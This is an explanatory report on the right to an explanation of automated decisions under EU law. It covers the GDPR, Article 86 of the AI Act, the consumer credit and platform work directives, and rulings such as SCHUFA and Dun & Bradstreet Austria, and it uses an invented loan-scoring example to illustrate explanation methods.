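# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: legal content, explanation methods and interface design

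## Automated decisions and the people they affect

Banks, employers and public authorities use computer systems to help them decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Such a decision is automated, in the broad sense, whenever the system's output influences the result, even if a member of staff signs the decision letter. An explanation is what the organisation tells the person about how it reached that result. According to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant has been unfairly disadvantaged. In the EU and the United States, the law now entitles some of these people to reasons. Explainability research (often shortened to XAI) studies how to make the output of such systems understandable, including both the technical methods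 and what human readers can take in.

### From data to a decision

A bank considering a loan cannot know in advance whether the applicant will repay, so it relies on things it can measure, called features, such as income or years in a job. A decision function turns a person's features into a single number, the score, and the bank decides by comparing the score with a threshold. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses f for the function, x for the person's features and t for the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan whenever f(x) < t.

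In a machine-learning system, developers fit the function to records of earlier cases with known outcomes, such as old loans, rather than writing it by hand. The score is often an estimated probability that the new applicant will repay.

An invented loan shows the parts at work and will serve as the standing example. A bank scores its applicants by this rule:

Score = 0.5 × income + 2 × savings − 10 × missed payments + years in current job

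Income and savings are in thousands of euros, and the bank approves a loan at a score of 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 32,000 euros, savings of 3,000 euros, one missed payment and two years in her current job. Her score is 0.5 × 32 + 2 × 3 − 10 × 1 + 2 = 14, so the bank refuses the loan. Real systems may use hundreds of features and a function too long to print, but they have the same parts.

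In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two senses in which a loan decision can be right or wrong. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. No bank can guarantee this, because a well-paid applicant with little debt may still lose her job and default. A bank can instead choose a threshold, τ, and lend whenever the probability of repayment given the applicant's features, p(x), exceeds it. A decision that follows this rule is "epistemically correct", meaning it is right given the information in those features, whatever happens later.

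The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and a stored version of the features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its decision depends on whether p̂(x̃) > τ. The bank can therefore depart from its own standard because the model's estimate is poor or because the stored features are wrong, and an outsider cannot tell which error occurred.

A bank cannot determine from data alone where the threshold should be. If the bank raises it, fewer borrowers will default, but more people who would have repaid will be turned away. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice as an ethical one that the lender has to make. An applicant may dispute the threshold, but that is a dispute about the bank's policy, not about how the bank applied it to her.

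### Where people come in

Few organisations describe their systems as deciding alone, but people can be involved at quite different stages. In one of the European Commission's draft examples for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, a system works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. In another, a system flags benefit applications that look irregular, and a case handler takes over only for those. The handler decides whether there was fraud, but the flag has already determined who faces the extra scrutiny and delay. In credit scoring, an agency computes a score and passes it to a lender, a landlord or a telephone company, which makes the decision.

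When a human makes the final decision, the formula explains only part of it. A loan officer who sees a score of 14 might follow it mechanically or weigh it against a letter from the applicant's employer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a person who wants to contest such a decision also needs to understand how the human decided in light of the model's recommendation. Analyzing the model can't provide this information, so someone has to record it.

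Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both. The affected person is the individual the deployer makes a decision about, and under Article 86 she requests an explanation from the deployer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses different terms. It calls the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data the controller, and one bank can be a provider, a deployer and a controller at once.

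Most of the AI Act's duties for such decisions apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count, including filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, and pricing life or health insurance. The credit entry does not cover systems that detect financial fraud or assess only companies. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's examples include a tool that translates benefit applications. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated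 processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, finances or behaviour. According to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), requiring a human to check the output does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

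### What a person may want from an explanation

A refused applicant may want to understand the result, find an error in it, challenge it, or do better next time. One letter is often meant to serve all four aims, but each requires different information.

Some evidence suggests that the public recognises all of these reasons. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed invented cases of credit scoring, job screening, stroke diagnosis and law enforcement. Some simply wanted to know how a system had reached its answer, or regarded an explanation as a sign of respect. Others wanted to catch mistakes, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal",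 and several cared most about what to change before applying again. The workshops show which reasons people give when a moderator asks them about hypothetical systems, but not how common each reason is among people who have received a refusal letter.

Not everyone wanted an explanation every time. Participants saw little need for one when a camera had photographed a car running a red light. One participant preferred the most accurate system, even if it gave no reasons, as long as there was still someone to discuss the result with, because some explanations would be too hard for them to understand anyway.

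Understanding is the least demanding aim. The applicant needs to learn which facts about her counted and how they led to the refusal, in terms she can follow. To find an error, she needs the specific values the bank used. She cannot tell from a letter that mentions "missed payments" that the missed payment in her file belongs to someone with the same name. She has to see the entry and, preferably, its source.

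To challenge a decision, a person needs more than the reasons for it. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that most legal and technical work has answered only "Why this decision?" and not "Was it correct?" In Stewart's example, an applicant learns that the reasons were a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She still cannot verify the assessment, test whether a different input would have changed it, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues list evidence that should lead a lender to reconsider by its own standards: a wrong feature value that changes the result once corrected, a relevant fact the model ignored, or conflicting predictions from other equally well-supported models. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds the model's uncertainty about the particular case, which may help to get the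 decision overturned even though it does not explain it.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers who obtained at least partial evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The second group is small, a single researcher coded all the disputes, and people with strong claims are more likely to litigate and to get evidence, so Stewart calls the finding diagnostic and not causal. It is consistent with the view that reasons alone are a weak basis for a challenge, but it doesn't show how many refused applicants would win if lenders gave them such evidence.

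Recourse is a realistic course of action by which a person can obtain a better decision later. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish it from contesting a decision. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and sets out to change her circumstances so that she becomes someone who will repay and the bank then lends to her, whereas an applicant who contests the decision holds that she would have repaid all along. Advice to build up savings is useful to the applicant seeking recourse, but it is close to an insult to someone whose file contains another person's missed payment, because it asks her to compensate for the bank's mistake.

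### One decision and the whole system

All these aims concern a single refusal, but an explanation can also cover the system as a whole: what it is for, what data it uses, how its score works, how often it errs and who supervises it. In the loan case, the formula and the cut-off of 20 describe the system, while the applicant's four values and her score of 14 describe the decision about her. She needs both kinds of information to redo the calculation.

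For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people to learn what lay people ask about whole systems. They recruited participants from a job agency and a housing complex inhabited mainly by retirees, and asked each to decide whether to adopt either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for the care of older people. Participants could question a researcher during two 15-minute periods. Their questions fell into the categories of data, system context, system usage and system specifications. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operated. Participants' confidence rose after the answers, although some had trouble judging how well they had understood. Because participants were deciding whether a system should be adopted, their questions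 may differ from those of a person whom the system has just turned down.

Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* observes that the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population may differ greatly from what an individual needs to understand and act on a decision about her. Participants in the workshops by Woodruff and colleagues made the same objection to a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. They said this accuracy might be a good reason to adopt the system but was no comfort to someone in the other 5 per cent.

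### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some decision functions are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. The loan formula is one, and the German credit agency SCHUFA has introduced a similar score for real use. The score ranges from 100 to 999, and consumers can calculate it by adding up their points for twelve criteria. The law firm PwC reports that the earlier method used about 250 data points. In the new score, a person with no payment disruptions receives 264 points for that criterion. Someone with a disruption that has since been resolved receives 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two years.

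People can add up their own score, but the sum does not explain why each criterion carries the points it does. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026 and found complaints about scores that fell, sometimes sharply, with the change of system and without any recognisable change in behaviour. Such complaints cannot show how many people lost points, but they do identify this missing explanation. The score does not fully explain a bank's decision either, since SCHUFA itself says that its score is one item among the various data banks use in a credit check. Many firms have also yet to adopt the new score. SCHUFA put the share of its former industry-score customers using it at around 25 per cent, with about half expected by the end of 2026.

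Other functions cannot be read in this way. A random forest, a common method for tables of personal data, combines the results of many branching decision rules. Even someone who had all the rules would struggle to say why one applicant failed. For such models, organisations use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its result. This may be a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number measuring how far it moved the score from some baseline. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the person's data that would have led to a different result.

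A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, so it can be clear and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the model correctly. In the invented loan case, anyone can check faithfulness against the formula, but an applicant refused on the basis of a random forest usually receives only the explanation and has nothing to check it against.

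## Who can ask for an explanation, and from whom

Four EU laws grant a right to an explanation, each on its own conditions, so a refused applicant first has to find out which law applies to her case and which organisation owes her an answer. The GDPR covers decisions that an organisation leaves more or less entirely to a computer. The AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system. Two directives, which member states have to turn into national law, add rights for consumers seeking credit and for people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers.

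### "Based solely on automated processing"

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask any controller whether it has made an automated decision about her. If it has, she can request "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The controller normally has one month to answer and may not charge a fee. The right depends on the conditions in Article 22(1), which AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) sets out. The controller must use personal data and base its decision solely on automated processing, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

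Organisations could easily avoid the right if one click by an employee meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement therefore counts only when the employee has the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, when it held that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts.

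The question is harder when one organisation computes a score and another makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a person a loan, and the applicant then asked SCHUFA about the score it had supplied to the lender. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

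The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract (see also Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, on this phrase). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender would usually not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

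Suppose the bank in the invented loan case had bought the score of 14 from an agency, and its loan officers turned down nearly everyone below 20. The applicant could then demand information about the score from the agency, even though she never applied to it. The judgment does not define how heavily a lender must rely on the score, so it is unclear whether she could do the same if the bank's officers overturned one refusal in four. AlgoSoc expects many processes that combine human and automated steps to remain outside Article 22, such as fraud flags that officials then investigate.

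### The dispute over whether the GDPR contains the right

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is not binding, while the articles refer only to "meaningful information". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that people therefore had only a right to learn in general terms how a system works. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text and had left it out. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right in Article 22(3) to contest an automated decision.

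Courts and their advisers were also divided. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required controllers to disclose only the general weight of each factor, not its weight in the individual case. Advocate General Pikamäe, advising the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, thought that people should also learn the reasons for their particular results. The Court left the question open in SCHUFA, but recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. Debate has since turned to what the explanation must contain.

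### The conditions of Article 86

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm, and relied on existing remedies for the rest. The right entered the Act later as Article 86, with little debate.

Article 86 applies to a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so the request goes to the deployer, not the provider. This wording is hard to apply to credit agencies, because an agency that runs its own scoring system is the deployer, but the lender takes the decision. It is unclear whether a lender that only buys the score is also a deployer.

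Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", as Article 22 of the GDPR does, so a rejected candidate can ask for an explanation even if a recruiter read every application and treated an AI ranking as one opinion among several. AlgoSoc supports this reading by pointing out that a deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure, which would make little sense if the system always decided alone. Article 86 also does not require personal data. A worker whose shifts depend on anonymised location data might have no claim under the GDPR but could have one under Article 86.

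The system must also be listed in Annex III, except under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because of a system managing the electricity supply therefore has no right to an explanation under this article. Article 6 also exempts systems that pose no significant risk. AlgoSoc warns that organisations may classify their own systems as harmless, and a person would then have to dispute the classification before getting an explanation.

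Finally, the decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, "in a way that they consider" to harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. A court decides whether the effect is significant enough, and will probably draw on case law about the GDPR's nearly identical phrase, but the person only has to believe that the decision harms them. A candidate who suspects that a ranking disadvantaged her because of her age doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking how the employer used the ranking. This is sensible, since she may need the explanation to find out whether she is right.

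The deployer has to respond only if someone asks, and Article 86 sets no deadline. Article 86(2) allows exceptions under EU or national law.

### Separate rights for borrowers and platform workers

Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit lets consumers ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Górski rightly describes this as a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. The explanation includes the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. An applicant can therefore request an explanation even if she cannot show how heavily a loan officer relied on her score. The directive does not cover mortgages, most loans above 100,000 euros or loans for a person's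 business.

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers any decision that an automated system takes or supports. It protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. A platform must explain such decisions without undue delay and give the worker a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker has not asked for them. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

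Member states had to adopt national rules on consumer credit by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The deadline for the platform rules was 2 December 2026. These dates bind governments, so if a country is late, a borrower cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### Which right comes first

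Article 86(3) limits the AI Act's right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not "otherwise" provide it. The GDPR's right therefore takes precedence, and every judgment that widens it narrows Article 86. The AI Act's right does not narrow the GDPR's in the same way. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its amended form, provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from special rules on matters such as correcting bias.

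Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because Article 18(8) of the credit directive already gives consumers an explanation. This is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans but too broad as a general claim. Mortgages and business loans to individuals fall outside the directive, and if a loan officer makes a real choice, the GDPR right may not apply either, which would leave only Article 86. Article 18(8) also displaces Article 86 only "to the extent" that it provides the same right. If a bank refuses a consumer partly for a reason unrelated to her creditworthiness, such as a limit on lending in her region, she could argue that this reason is a "main element" of the decision that Article 18(8) does not cover.

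AlgoSoc sees Article 86 as most valuable for decisions on public services and benefits. Algorithms often contribute to these decisions without determining them, and the outcomes can be serious for people who have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### When Article 86 starts to apply

The amending Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, left the starting date of Article 86 in doubt. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* makes no exception for that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules on classification. Those rules include Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk.

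A person who wants an explanation now can rely on the plain wording. Legislators rewrote the list of dates in 2026 and left Chapter IX alone. Annex III is not among the postponed sections either, so a court could check whether the system appears there. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, likewise advises companies to check the date of each obligation rather than assume all were postponed.

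A deployer can answer that Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", not every system on the list. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so the right covers none. Article 6 also contains the exemption for systems without significant risk. If Article 86 applied before that exemption did, deployers would have to give explanations for some minor systems in 2026 but not in 2028, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

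The text does not settle whether Article 86 already applies. The date favours the affected person, but the Act's structure supports the deployer's position, so until December 2027 she is safer relying on another right if she has one. Even if Article 86 does apply, it is difficult to use because a rejected candidate may not know that there was a ranking to ask about. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people that they use a high-risk system in decisions about them, but it belongs to Section 3, which has been postponed.

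As adopted in 2024, Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempted operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless the design later changed significantly. It gave operators of systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the amendments to the AI Act. Article 22 currently gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would have replaced this right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

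The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in its revised draft of 21 May 2026, restores the wording of a right, but recital 38 states that a controller may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. The draft does not amend Article 15(1)(h), but it would let controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as making the request to adversely affect a judicial procedure. Banks and employers might try to use this against people who want an explanation in order to sue, although preparing an honest claim is hardly abuse.

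None of this is law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that position in February 2027.

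### The rights in four cases

The table assumes that the organisation uses personal data, that the AI system is in Annex III and not exempt, and that the country concerned has put the directives into national law. "Date disputed" refers to the period before 2 December 2027.

| Case | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Other EU right | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's system refuses a consumer loan with no human involved | Applies | Adds little or nothing, because other rights come first | Article 18(8) of the credit directive | The bank, and also the credit agency if the bank draws strongly on its score |
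| A recruiter rejects a candidate after seeing an AI ranking | Applies only if the recruiter follows the ranking almost automatically | Applies if the recruiter makes a real choice; date disputed | None of the two directives | The employer |
| A case handler refuses a benefit after an AI recommendation | Applies only if the recommendation in effect determines the result | Applies if the handler makes a real choice; date disputed, and older systems may have until 2030 | None of the two directives, though national administrative law may require reasons | The benefit authority |
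| A delivery platform suspends a courier's account | Applies if software acts alone or the human role is symbolic | Adds little or nothing, because other rights come first | Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, with written reasons due by the day of suspension | The platform |

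## What the explanation must contain under EU law

The GDPR requires controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the AI Act requires deployers to provide "clear and meaningful explanations". Neither law lists what an explanation must contain, so much depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the word for the GDPR, in a dispute about a phone contract. Article 86 of the AI Act is too new for a comparable judgment, so lawyers have to infer what it requires from its wording and from the Court's ruling on the GDPR.

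### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, arose from a mobile operator's refusal to conclude or extend a contract with a woman identified as CK. The contract would have cost her ten euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

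CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this how the agency had forecast her behaviour, and that the agency should at least have given proper reasons for not telling her more.

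That court decision became final, but the agency still gave CK no new information. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcement authority, to enforce the decision. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough. CK then sued before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine exactly what the agency must hand over.

The Vienna court noticed that the agency's information did not fit the refusal of CK's contract. The score and other details she had received showed very good credit standing, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she was unable to pay ten euros a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

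The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data the agency had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

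In the invented loan case, the bank would have to disclose the applicant's four entries, the scoring rule and the points each entry earned. If it gave the same points to every income between 30,000 and 35,000 euros, it would also have to disclose those limits. The applicant could then recalculate her score of 14. The Vienna court believed that only such detail would allow anyone to verify an explanation, and that without verification a controller could send incorrect information. It asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR guarantees this level of detail.

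### What the Court required

The Court of Justice started with the GDPR's wording, which differs between languages, and did not go through the expert's list. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise the information's importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court concluded that the right covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a result.

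The Court then considered why people need the information. Under Article 22(3), they can express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers the result as well as how the mechanism works. A general description of the system, which is all Wachter and colleagues had thought the GDPR guaranteed, is no longer enough.

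The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Faithfulness is therefore a legal requirement, and a clear account of a method the agency didn't use doesn't meet it. The Court applied this to CK's two conflicting results. If the Vienna court confirms that the agency used a different profile for the phone company, CK is entitled to see that profile, and the agency must explain how it reached the real result and why that result differs from the one she was shown.

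The person must also be able to understand which of her personal data the decision used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's unofficial press release, describes the requirement as explaining which data were used "and how they have been used". The English judgment lacks the last phrase at this point, but it is hard to see how a controller could explain a procedure without covering how the data were used. Complexity does not excuse the controller, so a bank cannot refuse an explanation on the ground that it uses a random forest.

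The Court of Justice found that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires controllers to provide information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. This does not bar controllers from ever sending a formula. The rule in the loan case has four terms and needs only school arithmetic, so the bank could reasonably send it with the applicant's own figures filled in and a sentence about the cut-off of 20.

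When a model has hundreds of features, it is hard to give "all relevant information" and still be "concise", and the Court did not say how many factors a controller must mention. Its wording hints that the explanation need not cover every factor. When it rephrased the Vienna court's question, it asked whether people can demand an "exhaustive explanation", but it left "exhaustive" out of its answer.

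### The suggestion in paragraph 62

In paragraph 62, the Court added that the Vienna court "could, inter alia," accept information on how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the loan applicant that she would have scored 24 without the missed payment, or exactly 20 with savings of 6,000 euros instead of 3,000. It would have approved the loan in either case.

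*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary published days after the judgment, presents this information as part of what the controller must explain. The Court's wording is weaker, because "could" leaves the assessment to the national court and "inter alia" means that other forms of explanation may also be sufficient.

Such a statement may also be insufficient on its own, because the Court required an account of which data the decision used. If the bank tells the applicant only that she needed another 3,000 euros in savings, she does not learn that it counted a missed payment against her.

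The judgment gives CK less help in checking whether the agency's explanation is true, which was the Vienna court's main worry. The agency has to describe what it actually did, but the Court did not require it to provide the expert's comparison scores or any other means of testing that description. CK can check whether the agency holds correct data about her, because Article 15(1) separately entitles her to see those data. If the agency invokes trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much CK may see.

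### Are the weights part of the explanation?

The Court also did not state whether a person must be told how much each item counted. Several authorities and courts in Austria and Germany have since held that this is required.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies two weeks after the judgment. It said that a general description of the scoring method would probably no longer be enough, and that agencies' answers had to address each person's case. It also said agencies could include the information described in paragraph 62.

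The authority applied this standard in September 2025 to the case of a man who had tried to switch energy supplier. According to his complaint, he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds within one minute. The supplier had automatically requested his RiskIndicator, a score on which lower values are better, from the agency KSV1870. By his account the score was 403, and a later letter suggested that the supplier automatically refused anyone at 400 or above.

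When the customer asked for an explanation, the agency sent him a list of variables that it uses in the score if it has data on them, and told him that they could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The supplier referred him to the agency's list. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that both companies had violated his right to meaningful information. Most of such a list would be the same for any customer, and he could not learn from it that he had apparently missed the limit by a few points.

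The authority gave both companies four weeks to send an explanation that an average person could understand. They had to state which specific data and which mathematical and statistical principles produced the score, how much and in what way each input affected the result, and what the score could mean for a contract. The authority accepted the supplier's automated refusal as lawful because the supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month and could not realistically check them by hand, but still required an explanation. noyb (2025), the data protection group that represented the man, noted that the decision was not final and expected the companies to appeal.

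German courts have reached similar results. The Regional Court in Bayreuth held in April 2025 that an agency must explain which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth (2025)). Late that year, the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice, ruled on a consumer's score of 85.96 per cent. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weighting behind the score. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that the court considered abstract or general information insufficient and ordered Hesse's data protection authority to act, but let the authority choose how.

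The Regional Court Munich II dismissed a claim in April 2025, holding that a person cannot demand the logic of a score when there is no automated decision under Article 22 (LG München II (2025)). That is a disagreement about when the right applies, but the court also accepted that an agency may keep its algorithm secret, which is harder to reconcile with the Bayreuth ruling.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since confirmed that the right covers only a score behind a concrete decision, not one that a company might use later. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, but the lower court had not established that the company then made any decision about him. The explanation must therefore relate to a specific decision, and the person may first have to show that the decision was made.

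A second judgment from the same day, 11 June 2026, concerns the general economic statistics that an agency uses in its calculation. The consumer argued that these were linked to his age and place of residence. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the court did not regard them as personal data, so a consumer cannot obtain them through the ordinary right of access. The court left open whether an agency must disclose them as part of the logic involved. If such statistics lower someone's score, an explanation that covers only their payment record will omit part of the reason.

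Germany has also legislated on scoring, in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which is due to apply from November 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes the section as the country's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring, with more specific transparency requirements.

### Penalties for poor explanations

Authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions, though less often than headlines suggest. In the clearest recent example, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them sufficient information when they asked for reasons. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be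 able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way.

This fine did concern explanations, but it offers little help in drafting one because the commissioner's announcement does not describe the answers the customers received. The company accepted the fine, so no court reviewed the standard. The commissioner reduced the amount considerably because the company had worked to improve its process.

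In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros under provisions including Article 15(1)(h), after the bank's software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history (Enforcement Tracker). According to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine for violating GDPR*, the bank told him how its scoring worked in general but nothing about his own case. The authority required an individual explanation almost two years before the Court of Justice did.

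Dutch courts dealt with the question earlier, in cases brought by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. In 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Ola to disclose "the main assessment criteria and their role" in certain automated decisions. The court reasoned that drivers had to be able to understand the criteria and check whether the processing was correct and lawful (EU Law Analysis, 2021). An employer could meet this standard without giving the exact weight of each factor, so it is less demanding than the Bayreuth court's.

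The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three related cases on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises one in which drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. It also describes a case in which drivers asked Ola about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The third concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the requests for information.

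Uber did not fully comply with a court order to provide information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance.

In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber, 824,990,000 euros, after French drivers complained about events between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, Uber's software had blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as Article 22, on automated decisions, and Article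 13, on what a company must tell people when it collects their data.

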